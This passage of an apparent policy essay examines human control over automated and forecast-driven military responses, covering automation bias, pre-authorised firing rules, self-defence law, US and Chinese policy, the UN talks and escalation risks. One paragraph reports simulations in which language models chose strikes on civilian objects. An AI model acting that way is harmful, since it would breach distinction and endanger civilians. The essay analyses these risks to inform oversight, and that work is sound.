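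Independent information may be the hardest condition to maintain. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, describes machines taking over much of the work of sorting data, detecting anomalies, correlating signals and suggesting explanations. An officer who then reviews a recommendation may be checking it against evidence the same software selected.

Diplomats and campaigners call the standard "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group, says its core elements include an informed moral and legal assessment, a system with predictable and explainable effects, limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and no changes to the system without such control. At UN talks in March 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". That standard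 is much weaker for fast responses, because the captain with eight incoming missiles could act in good faith and still be unable to affect the outcome.

### Approving, supervising and authorising in advance

The five conditions require different things depending on when the person comes in.

| Condition | Approving each action | Supervising with a veto | Authorising in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
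| **Time** | Enough to judge before the response is due | Enough to spot a mistake and stop it | Hours or days beforehand, none at the moment itself |
| **Independent information** | A second source on this target | A second source, and a display of what the system is about to do | Knowledge of the area and the opponent, but not of this target |
| **Understanding of limits** | When to doubt a recommendation | When to doubt the system's silence as well as its actions | Which cases will meet the conditions, including unwanted ones |
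| **Authority to refuse** | Withholding approval | Cancelling without asking a superior | Narrowing the conditions or leaving the system off |
| **Way to stop** | Doing nothing | Acting before the deadline | An end date, a limit on shots, and a link for withdrawing permission |

Approval and veto differ most when the person does nothing. If an overwhelmed officer freezes, a system that needs approval doesn't fire, while one with a veto does. Approval is therefore better when a mistaken response would do more harm than a missed attack, as with a strike on another country's airfield. A veto makes more sense when the reverse is true, as with a ship's last defence.

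A supervisor can have the authority to veto a shot but not enough time to use it. Suppose a system announces each shot five seconds ahead. A supervisor who needs one second to notice the announcement, four to compare the track with another source and one to press the stop button will be a second late. A longer warning would help, but a ship that first detects a missile 33 seconds away loses the chance to fire a second shot if it waits even five seconds. Supervisors must also stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and Gaube and colleagues note that people do this poorly.

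### Do people check a machine's advice?

Giving a person the time and authority to intervene achieves little if they accept the machine's recommendations without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the person's own judgment.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both among cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets invited in May 2025, 236 took part. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

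Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the wing's taper and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

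Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Algorithm aversion was almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. People seem to have ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but this measure of aversion is crude because it counts anyone who received correct advice and did not switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine versions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The 516 rounds therefore appear to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was right from the start would count as averse. Kahn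 and colleagues acknowledge that people may not switch because they are confident in their first answer.

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI could explain the cadets' lower automation bias, though they cannot prove it. Their regression offers little support for exposure to AI as an explanation, because a person's AI background did not predict bias once the model controlled for being at West Point. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

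The participants were students taking a survey with no lives at stake, and the two groups answered three years apart. The experiment measured only whether people acted on bad advice. It could not test whether they would act when a machine failed to give advice when it should have, a problem that supervisors face.

Two features of the design probably overstate how well people would check advice in service. Everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a supervisor may see the software's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore be least careful when checking the highly reliable systems that any navy would want.

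The public sample came from an older study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults and found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it. People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the result suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more than no course would.

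Other research has found much higher rates of automation bias. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite work in which people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. The rate evidently depends on the task, so neither figure can be applied to a warship's operations room.

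A newer medical experiment tested time pressure directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave AI advice to people doing pathology tasks, and found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. But it did increase reliance on the AI and appeared to make the resulting errors worse. The study measured reliance by the weight people gave to advice, which is roughly

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

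Someone who first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 45% has moved half of the way towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. If time pressure raises the weight to 0.8, the final answer is 54%. The person makes the same kind of mistake but ends up closer to the AI's wrong estimate. According to the study, its way of simulating time pressure may have affected the result. AI advice also seemed to offset some of the overall loss of accuracy under pressure, so removing the AI would not necessarily have helped.

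The value of a human check also depends on how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations to respond, of which ten are wrong, and approves wrong ones at the cadets' rate of 8%. The review prevents about nine wrong responses. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of the 990 correct recommendations, it blocks 99 justified responses. The review then does more good than harm only if a wrong response is at least 11 times as harmful as a blocked justified one. That is plausible when the response is a pre-emptive strike, but implausible when it is shooting down a missile about to hit the ship.

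### Is setting the conditions a form of control?

Supporters of automation place the human decision earlier for the fastest responses. White calls this putting "humans before the loop" and thinks that designing the limits of a fight may become the commander's main responsibility. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the US National Defense University's INSS, proposes moving people out of the decision cycle into a supervisory position, where they would set the intent, parameters and engagement criteria. According to a UN transcript, Turkey told the UN talks in September 2026 that the agreed text did not require constant direct control or rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised.

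The claim is reasonable in simple cases. Suppose a captain authorises the ship to fire up to eight interceptors over the next six hours at anything that flies faster than 250 m/s, below 100 m, and on a course to pass within 500 m. The captain can picture what will meet these conditions, check that no friendly flights are due, and withdraw the permission, and so makes a real choice about what the ship will shoot at.

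Suppose a damaged friendly jet, returning home with no working radio, flies low and fast past the ship. It meets every condition for firing, so the ship fires. The captain never thought of this case and would have held fire. The captain controlled what kind of object the ship would fire at, but not this particular shot.

No list of exceptions can cover everything, so the practical answer is to limit the damage from unforeseen cases. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, would have states restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. If a person must renew the ship's permission to fire after every two shots, it can fire at most two mistaken shots before a person reviews the situation.

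Such limits work less well for behaviour forecasts. A commander might authorise jamming whenever software estimates the chance of an attack at above 90%. If an earthquake then struck the opponent's border region, the opponent's army would send trucks, helicopters and thousands of troops, which the software might mistake for preparation for an attack. Anyone following the news would understand the deployment, but the commander's rule would have no exception for earthquakes. Allowing only one jamming operation would not help much, because the first one could start a crisis.

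A commander may also be unable to understand the conditions that trigger an automatic response. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a forecasting model may use thousands of inputs, each with many possible values. A commander who approves the rule "act above 90%" cannot picture which combinations would score above 90%, so in practice the commander has authorised the model's judgement.

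In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked negotiators to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. The expert group's final report affirms the need for human control and judgement but still omits those four properties, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes.

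Explanations alone would not solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues find that explainability and transparency do not guarantee real understanding, and Kahn and colleagues report that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely. It might help more to run the proposed rule on the past year's data and show the commander every day on which it would have acted. If the list included two exercises and a public holiday, the commander would learn that harmless events can trigger the rule. However, the past year may not contain anything like the next crisis.

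In long operations, a permission can also outlast the reasons for it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that the commander misses a change, such as a ceasefire or a new civilian air route, that should make them withdraw the permission. After 30 days, the chance that the permission is out of date is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If it expires every 24 hours and someone properly reconsiders it each time, the chance stays at about 2%.

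The UN draft would also stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person, but the situation could still change while the parameters stay the same. A proposal by the ICRC (2026), the international Red Cross body, would partly address this by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A warship remains a warship from month to month, but a military compound can become a school, as one did in Minab. Short expiry dates also help, although people who must renew an authorization every day may start signing it without checking whether the situation has changed.

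Pre-authorisation therefore gives a commander real control when the conditions are simple enough to picture, the worst unforeseen case is tolerable, and the permission expires soon. A ship's close-in gun in empty sea can meet all three requirements, but an automatic strike triggered by a forecast of an opponent's choice doesn't reliably meet any of them.

### Calm rules and stressed people

A good reply to these objections is that a rule officers write in peacetime may be better than any decision they would make in 19 seconds. People under attack are tired, frightened and short of time, and they misread good data, as the crew of the Vincennes did. In peacetime, officers can consult lawyers, test the rule in simulation and hear from colleagues who disagree.

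The reply is right about the quality of the thinking, but the people who write the rule lack information that the people in the crisis have. Which matters more depends on how often something unforeseen happens. Suppose a stressed crew misjudges 5% of cases. A rule misjudges 1% of the cases its authors foresaw and half of those they did not. If a proportion u of cases is unforeseen, the rule's error rate is

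0.01(1 − u) + 0.5u,

which is below 5% as long as u is less than about 8%. For objects diving at a warship, u is probably well below that. For an opponent's decisions in a crisis, where much of what matters is new, it could easily be higher.

A commander can get some of both advantages by letting people on the spot narrow the rule but not widen it. The crew could then choose not to fire on the damaged jet if it had time, but could not decide in a panic to shoot at something the rule excludes. People still die if the crew wrongly holds fire, so this arrangement is best where firing by mistake is the greater danger.

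### Who is responsible when a pre-authorised system errs?

Suppose an air-defence battery in automatic mode shoots down a relief aircraft under firing conditions that a commander set that morning. The commander bears much of the responsibility if the flight was on the day's schedule and the conditions failed to exclude it. The operator also bears much of it if they recognised the aircraft and had a working stop button and enough time to use it, but did nothing. The developer is at fault if it knew from tests that the software confused such aircraft with missiles and did not disclose this. The state is at fault if it fielded the battery with a known defect or gave the crew too little training. Several parties can be at fault at once, and one party's fault does not excuse another's.

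Sometimes the aircraft will be lost even though everyone acted reasonably. Perhaps no individual deserves blame, but the state chose to field a system that would occasionally make such mistakes, and it should investigate and answer for the loss. This is compatible with the UN draft, under which states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions throughout the weapon's life and cannot transfer this responsibility to machines.

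The campaign Stop Killer Robots went further in its *Statement on Box V* to the talks (March 2026), arguing that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This seems right about an operator who had no time to intervene, but less convincing about the person who switched the system on. A driver who knowingly sets out with failing brakes is responsible for the crash even though nobody could have stopped the car, and a commander who releases a weapon that nobody can control is responsible in the same way.

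Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. The officer whom an Army board wanted reprimanded after the second Patriot shootdown may be an example. Kahn and colleagues argue that if senior officers write standing procedures instructing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault for the resulting errors, rather than a biased operator.

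Responsibility is hardest to trace when a decision is hidden in the software. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders cannot see the political choices embedded in a system's design. A confidence threshold is one example. Under the threshold rule, a default of 90% is correct only if a false response does nine times as much harm as a missed attack. An engineer who picks 90% because it is a round number makes that judgement for the country, and a commander who leaves the setting alone adopts it, perhaps without knowing. States could prevent this by recording who chose each setting and why.

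### Audits, pauses and practice without the system

White proposes randomised cognitive audits, in which staff officers must reconstruct by hand the data and logic behind a machine-generated plan. White cites no trial of these audits. Kahn and colleagues provide some indirect support, reporting that the most effective design measures against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

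Audits are unlikely to catch many individual mistakes. If a headquarters produces 10,000 plans a year, 1% of them are seriously flawed and staff audit 2% at random, the audits will cover about two of the 100 flawed plans. Recurring faults are easier to find, because a fault that affects 50 plans has about a 64% chance of appearing in at least one audited plan. The larger benefit of auditing is probably that officers keep practising the analysis.

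Officers who start an audit from the machine's plan may construct a plausible story to justify it, particularly if the software is a neural network whose reasoning they cannot inspect. It would be safer for some of them to make their own assessment before they see the machine's, as the West Point participants did. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat suggest "narrative audits", which would make commanders record their reasoning and be accountable for it. The record would also help investigators after an error.

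The reader who criticised White's account of Boyd wants "disciplined pauses" before people act on a machine's output, with the length set by the level of command and the consequences. During a pause, staff would ask whether a label is a fact or a probability, and which single indicator would most change their assessment. The pathology experiment gives this some support, because people relied more on AI when they were short of time. But a pause is not possible when a missile is 33 seconds away, and when there is time for one, it helps only if someone uses it to obtain or examine evidence, as US officers did in June 1980.

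Regular practice without the system addresses the slow loss of skill. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using AI erodes the expertise people need to oversee it. They cite an observational study of doctors that raised this concern about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want headquarters to keep an analogue fallback, which would also help if an enemy disabled the software.

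Exercises with the software off take training time, but they can show whether a crew's veto is a real check on the system. If the crew can no longer tell an airliner from an attacker in the time available, the commander should treat its system as fully automatic and restrict it accordingly.

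## Law and policy on using force because of a forecast

An automatic response can be illegal even when a commander fully controls it. International law has one set of rules on when a state may use force and another on how its forces must fight. A strike must comply with both, and neither sets a probability that a forecast must reach before a state may act on it.

### When a state may strike first

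The UN Charter bans force between states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about whether they must wait for the attack.

The classic standard for using force before an attack comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Under this standard, a state may use force first only if an attack is very close and nothing short of force would stop it. Some governments and lawyers have since read the law more strictly, and others more loosely.

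| Reading | What the state must show | Is a 90% forecast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack under way** | The opponent has launched its attack or irrevocably begun it | No, if it forecasts a decision the opponent has yet to make |
| **Imminent attack** | An attack is about to happen and only force can stop it | Sometimes, if it covers the next minutes or hours |
| **Last chance** | Waiting would lose the last opportunity to stop an expected attack | Possibly, even if the attack is weeks away |
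| **Growing threat** | The opponent may attack at some later date | Yes, but few states accept this reading |

Shooting down a missile in flight is easy to justify under all four readings. The choice of reading matters much more for a strike before launch. A UN expert panel accepted the "imminent attack" reading in 2004 and said that a state facing a more distant threat should go to the Security Council. Britain and the United States have moved towards "last chance", mainly to justify strikes on terrorist groups, and they count the probability of an attack as one factor among several. The United States defended something close to "growing threat" in its 2002 security strategy, although in 1981 it had joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel called a future danger.

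A forecast can also give a high chance of attack without showing that an attack is about to happen. If software forecasts a 90% chance of attack within 30 days, and the risk is the same every day, the chance of an attack tomorrow is 1 − 0.1^(1/30), or about 7%. That forecast might still support a "last chance" argument.

Whether a strike is necessary depends on what would happen if the state did something less drastic. If a public mobilisation would cut the chance of attack from 90% to 10%, the strike is probably unnecessary, even if the 90% figure is accurate. To judge necessity, a government therefore needs a forecast of the chance of attack under each option, rather than a single score.

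Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation" describes an emergency that a state must prove it faced. Someone still has to judge that no other means would work, although supporters of automation might point out that they want automatic systems for exactly this situation. If software warned of the attack a week ahead, the government had time to deliberate.

A state that strikes first must defend its decision afterwards, since Article 51 of the UN Charter requires it to report to the Security Council. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice found the evidence that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American frigate "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the US claim of self-defence. That explosion had already happened, whereas a government that prevented an attack would have to prove that the attack had been coming, perhaps by disclosing how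 secret software produced its forecast.

Israel's leaders faced this difficulty on the morning of 6 October 1973, when they finally had good warning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack. Elazar wanted to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared that the world would blame Israel for starting the war and that the United States would not help. A confidence threshold would not have accounted for those risks unless someone had included them in F, the harm from a false response, even though the forecast of attack was correct.

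### Hostile intent and the captain's authority

A ship's captain can fire at an attacking aircraft without waiting for a government decision. The US standing rules of engagement give unit commanders the right and duty to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", which means a threat of imminent force. Under these rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

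Officers who judge hostile intent are forecasting behaviour, usually from signs such as an aircraft's course, its radar emissions and its failure to answer warnings. The captain of the USS Vincennes judged that Iran Air Flight 655 was hostile and shot it down. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but Iran and the United States settled in 1996 without the United States admitting liability, so the court never ruled on whether an honest but mistaken forecast excused the shooting.

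This authority covers a response to the threat facing the unit. It justifies firing an interceptor at an approaching aircraft far more clearly than firing a missile at the airfield the aircraft came from. Networked software could blur this distinction. For example, a system might combine weak signs from 20 ships, calculate that an attack on the fleet is likely, and launch missiles at three airfields. The fleet would then have started a war under rules written for a ship protecting itself, even though no captain had seen hostile intent. A state should treat that response as a national decision, even if every missile comes from a ship with authority to defend itself.

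### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies from the first shot of a war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains the fullest statement of the law's rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lets an attacker consider an object's "purpose", which lawyers usually understand as its intended future use, so applying the law sometimes requires a forecast. A civilian bridge can become a lawful target because enemy tanks are about to cross it. The rule is stricter for people. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a forecast that someone will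 join a militia next month does not make that person a lawful target.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, considers it straightforward for software to distinguish targets in the sky but not in a war-torn street, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The mistaken shootdowns of the Tornado and Flight 655 suggest that Ramos is too optimistic about the sky. Ramos also describes authorising fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009, which wounded two US Rangers, after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated an enemy there. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to decide.

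Language models have done badly at distinction in simulations. Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose actions for states (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini, so an armed force's choice of model affects its legal risk. These are old, general-purpose models, and the results are weak evidence of how a current model trained for military work would behave.

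Under the proportionality rule, the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The forecast's reliability affects both sides of this comparison. Suppose each strike on a suspected missile launcher kills two civilians on average. If 90% of the warnings are right, ten strikes prevent nine attacks and kill 20 civilians. If only 9% are right, preventing nine attacks takes 100 strikes, which kill 200 civilians. The law has no formula for when harm is excessive, but a commander who doesn't know how often the warnings are right can't make the comparison properly.

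Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The protocol places most of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The US similarly holds that the law binds people, not weapons. These judgements therefore fall mainly to the people who set the conditions for an automatic response and switch it on.

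Officers can make most of the legal judgments for an attack in advance when the weapon is a ship's gun in empty sea, where the captain can reasonably expect little civilian harm. This is much harder for a pre-authorised strike on a bridge. An officer may correctly judge at midnight that nobody will be on the bridge, but if the forecast triggers the strike at noon, buses may be queuing there. The duty to cancel an attack causes the most trouble, because nobody can notice a change before it happens. The officer could forbid the strike in daylight or require a fresh image of the bridge, but someone would have to foresee each such problem.

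### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, legal review, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and limits on the time and area of an engagement. If a weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or request operator input.

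Under the directive, autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the operating environment can require a new review. The directive does not mention forecasts of an opponent's behaviour, so whether a system needs approval depends on the kind of response it makes.

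| Response to a forecast | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Supervised gun fires at a missile attacking a crewed ship | Exempt from senior review |
| Weapon automatically jams a radar without lethal or physical force | Probably exempt, even without supervision |
| Software starts a cyber operation | Outside the directive |
| Planning aid recommends a strike | Outside the directive if the aid is not part of a weapon system |
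| Missile battery automatically strikes an airfield before an attack | Senior review, twice |

Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on testing, law and human judgement. The exemption for local defence covers weapons that intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", so it would be hard to apply to an attack that the opponent has not yet attempted. The directive therefore applies its heaviest scrutiny to the most dangerous response, the pre-emptive strike, but it is lenient about jamming and cyber operations, which can also alarm an opponent. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", which is when a government would be most tempted to field a system that acts automatically on forecasts.

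Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue that officials read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions and overlook the software that commands them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing definitions. Bondar and Mande's case is stronger for predictive command and control, because a network that selects targets and sends firing orders makes the important choice, whichever missile carries it out.

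The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. It calls for reliable and controllable systems and also aims to speed up the adoption of AI. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy.

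A directive is also easier to change than a law. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a warning that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise the directive without Congress. It also reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the update would prevent harm from autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The provision would bind the department only if it stayed in the final law.

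### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed partly over whether a supplier may impose limits that the law does not. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a new Pentagon policy required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon then acted against the company.

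No general law bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" can include them. The government can reasonably object to letting a company decide how a country defends itself, particularly if the company could restrict the software during a war. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or change it materially without approval. In September 2026, an appeals court accepted a similar security argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

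A company that wins such a dispute can still restrict only its own models, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Legislation would apply to every supplier and would also answer the objection that a private firm should not make the rules.

### China's published position

China, unlike the United States, has supported a legal ban on some autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it divided them into "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control for its entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon must remain under human control, and a person must be able to suspend it at any time.

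If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover very little, and would not cover an automatic strike system with a working stop button. The conditions for acceptable weapons could be stricter than the US directive, depending on what "human control" means. If a person must be able to stop every engagement in time, it would be hard for some close-in defences to comply, but most would comply if a general power to switch the system off is enough.

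China publicly takes a strict view of self-defence. In its 2005 position paper on UN reform, it opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51 and said the Security Council should decide whether an urgent threat exists. On that view, a state could not lawfully strike first on the basis of its own software's forecast of an attack. Chinese military writing is more permissive. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, suggests that an opponent's political or strategic move can count as the first shot and justify a military response.

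China does not appear to have published an internal approval process like the one in Directive 3000.09, so it is hard to tell how its forces apply these positions. The US process is more public, but its approvals are largely secret.

### The UN talks after November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating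 one.

The conference instead told its expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The group now has to produce a text, but any state that blocked a treaty this year can block one again in 2028.

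Supporters of a treaty don't yet agree on its terms. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Cove, an Australian Army publication, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, whereas NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities, but they are only recommendations. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against such a resolution. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations without consensus. States did this outside the UN for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but the main military powers stayed out and might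 do so again.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers planning aids as well as weapons. It is not legally binding, but it asks endorsing states to test systems, train users and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not.

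Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of predictive command and control, because the treaty talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. If a president orders a first strike because software forecast an attack and recommended striking first, the weapon used may not be autonomous. The strike's legality would still depend on Article 51 of the UN Charter.

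### Human control of nuclear weapons

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

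The statements on human control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision itself. The first version of the 2023 political declaration included the wording about informing decisions, but the United States removed the nuclear passage before other states endorsed the text.

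The word "informing" matters because software can influence a nuclear decision long before anyone gives an order. Jensen and colleagues note that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. Suppose software shows a president a 99% probability of attack and three possible responses, all of them nuclear. The president makes the final choice, but if the real probability is 9%, or if the software left out the option of waiting for data from a second sensor, the software has already determined much of the outcome.

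The broader promise could cover this case, but it doesn't define which actions are "critical" or specify how much checking a human must do. None of the seven statements gives other states a way to verify it, and none covers automatic conventional responses. A state could leave every nuclear decision to humans and still let software jam or strike a radar that its opponent uses to watch for nuclear attack.

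## How automated responses can escalate a crisis

Suppose software jams a radar that an opponent uses to watch for nuclear attack. The software may have wrongly forecast an attack. Even if the forecast was right and the jamming was purely defensive, the opponent's officers know only that their screens have gone blank, as they might in the first minutes of a nuclear strike. The side that jammed the radar may also have acted first because it feared that the opponent's software would soon forecast its next move and act on the forecast.

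These three routes to escalation need different remedies. More accurate software would produce fewer false forecasts but would do little about defensive acts that look like attacks. It could also worsen the fear of pre-emption, because a side that expects its opponent to see its moves earlier has a reason to make them earlier.

### False forecasts

White describes how a faulty sensor or a planted signal could cause one side's software to make a false forecast with high confidence and act pre-emptively. That act could lead the other side's software to make its own false forecast and respond, and both sides could slide into an "algorithmic flash war" before their leaders know that a crisis has begun.

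Neither side could measure the risk of an automatic exchange by testing its own system. Suppose each system has a 1% chance per year of acting on a false forecast, and any such act has a 50% chance of triggering the other system. The chance of an exchange is then about 1% a year, or 18% over 20 years. Each side might be able to estimate its own 1%, but the 50% depends on the opponent's secret settings and on how two programs that have never interacted before would respond to each other.

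The false alarm from Soviet satellites in September 1983 went no further because the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, attributed it to computer error. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that if he had reported it, Soviet leaders might have ordered nuclear retaliation immediately.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives figures that suggest how little time those leaders would have had. The satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, and the older ground radars about 13. Soviet leaders might have had ten minutes at most to confer and give orders, and in exercises some crews launched within three minutes of receiving an order. If the leaders had waited for the radars to confirm an attack and then taken the full ten minutes, they would have had no time to spare.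 Relying on the satellites alone would have given them another 17 minutes, but would have meant acting on a false warning.

A predict-act system using the same data would probably have fired, since the warning carried the highest confidence and would have passed almost any threshold. A false forecast could not have triggered Perimeter, the semi-automatic launch system that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, because Perimeter responded to a nuclear explosion that had already happened. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect an explosion on Soviet soil, and then checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

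### Defensive acts that look like attacks

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs practised releasing nuclear weapons. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, list several features that could have worried a Soviet observer. The wider series of exercises that autumn included radio-silent flights carrying 16,000 US troops to Europe. Participants put on protective suits and moved to an alternate war headquarters, and NATO used a new format for its nuclear release messages. All of these resembled items on Soviet intelligence's list of warning signs.

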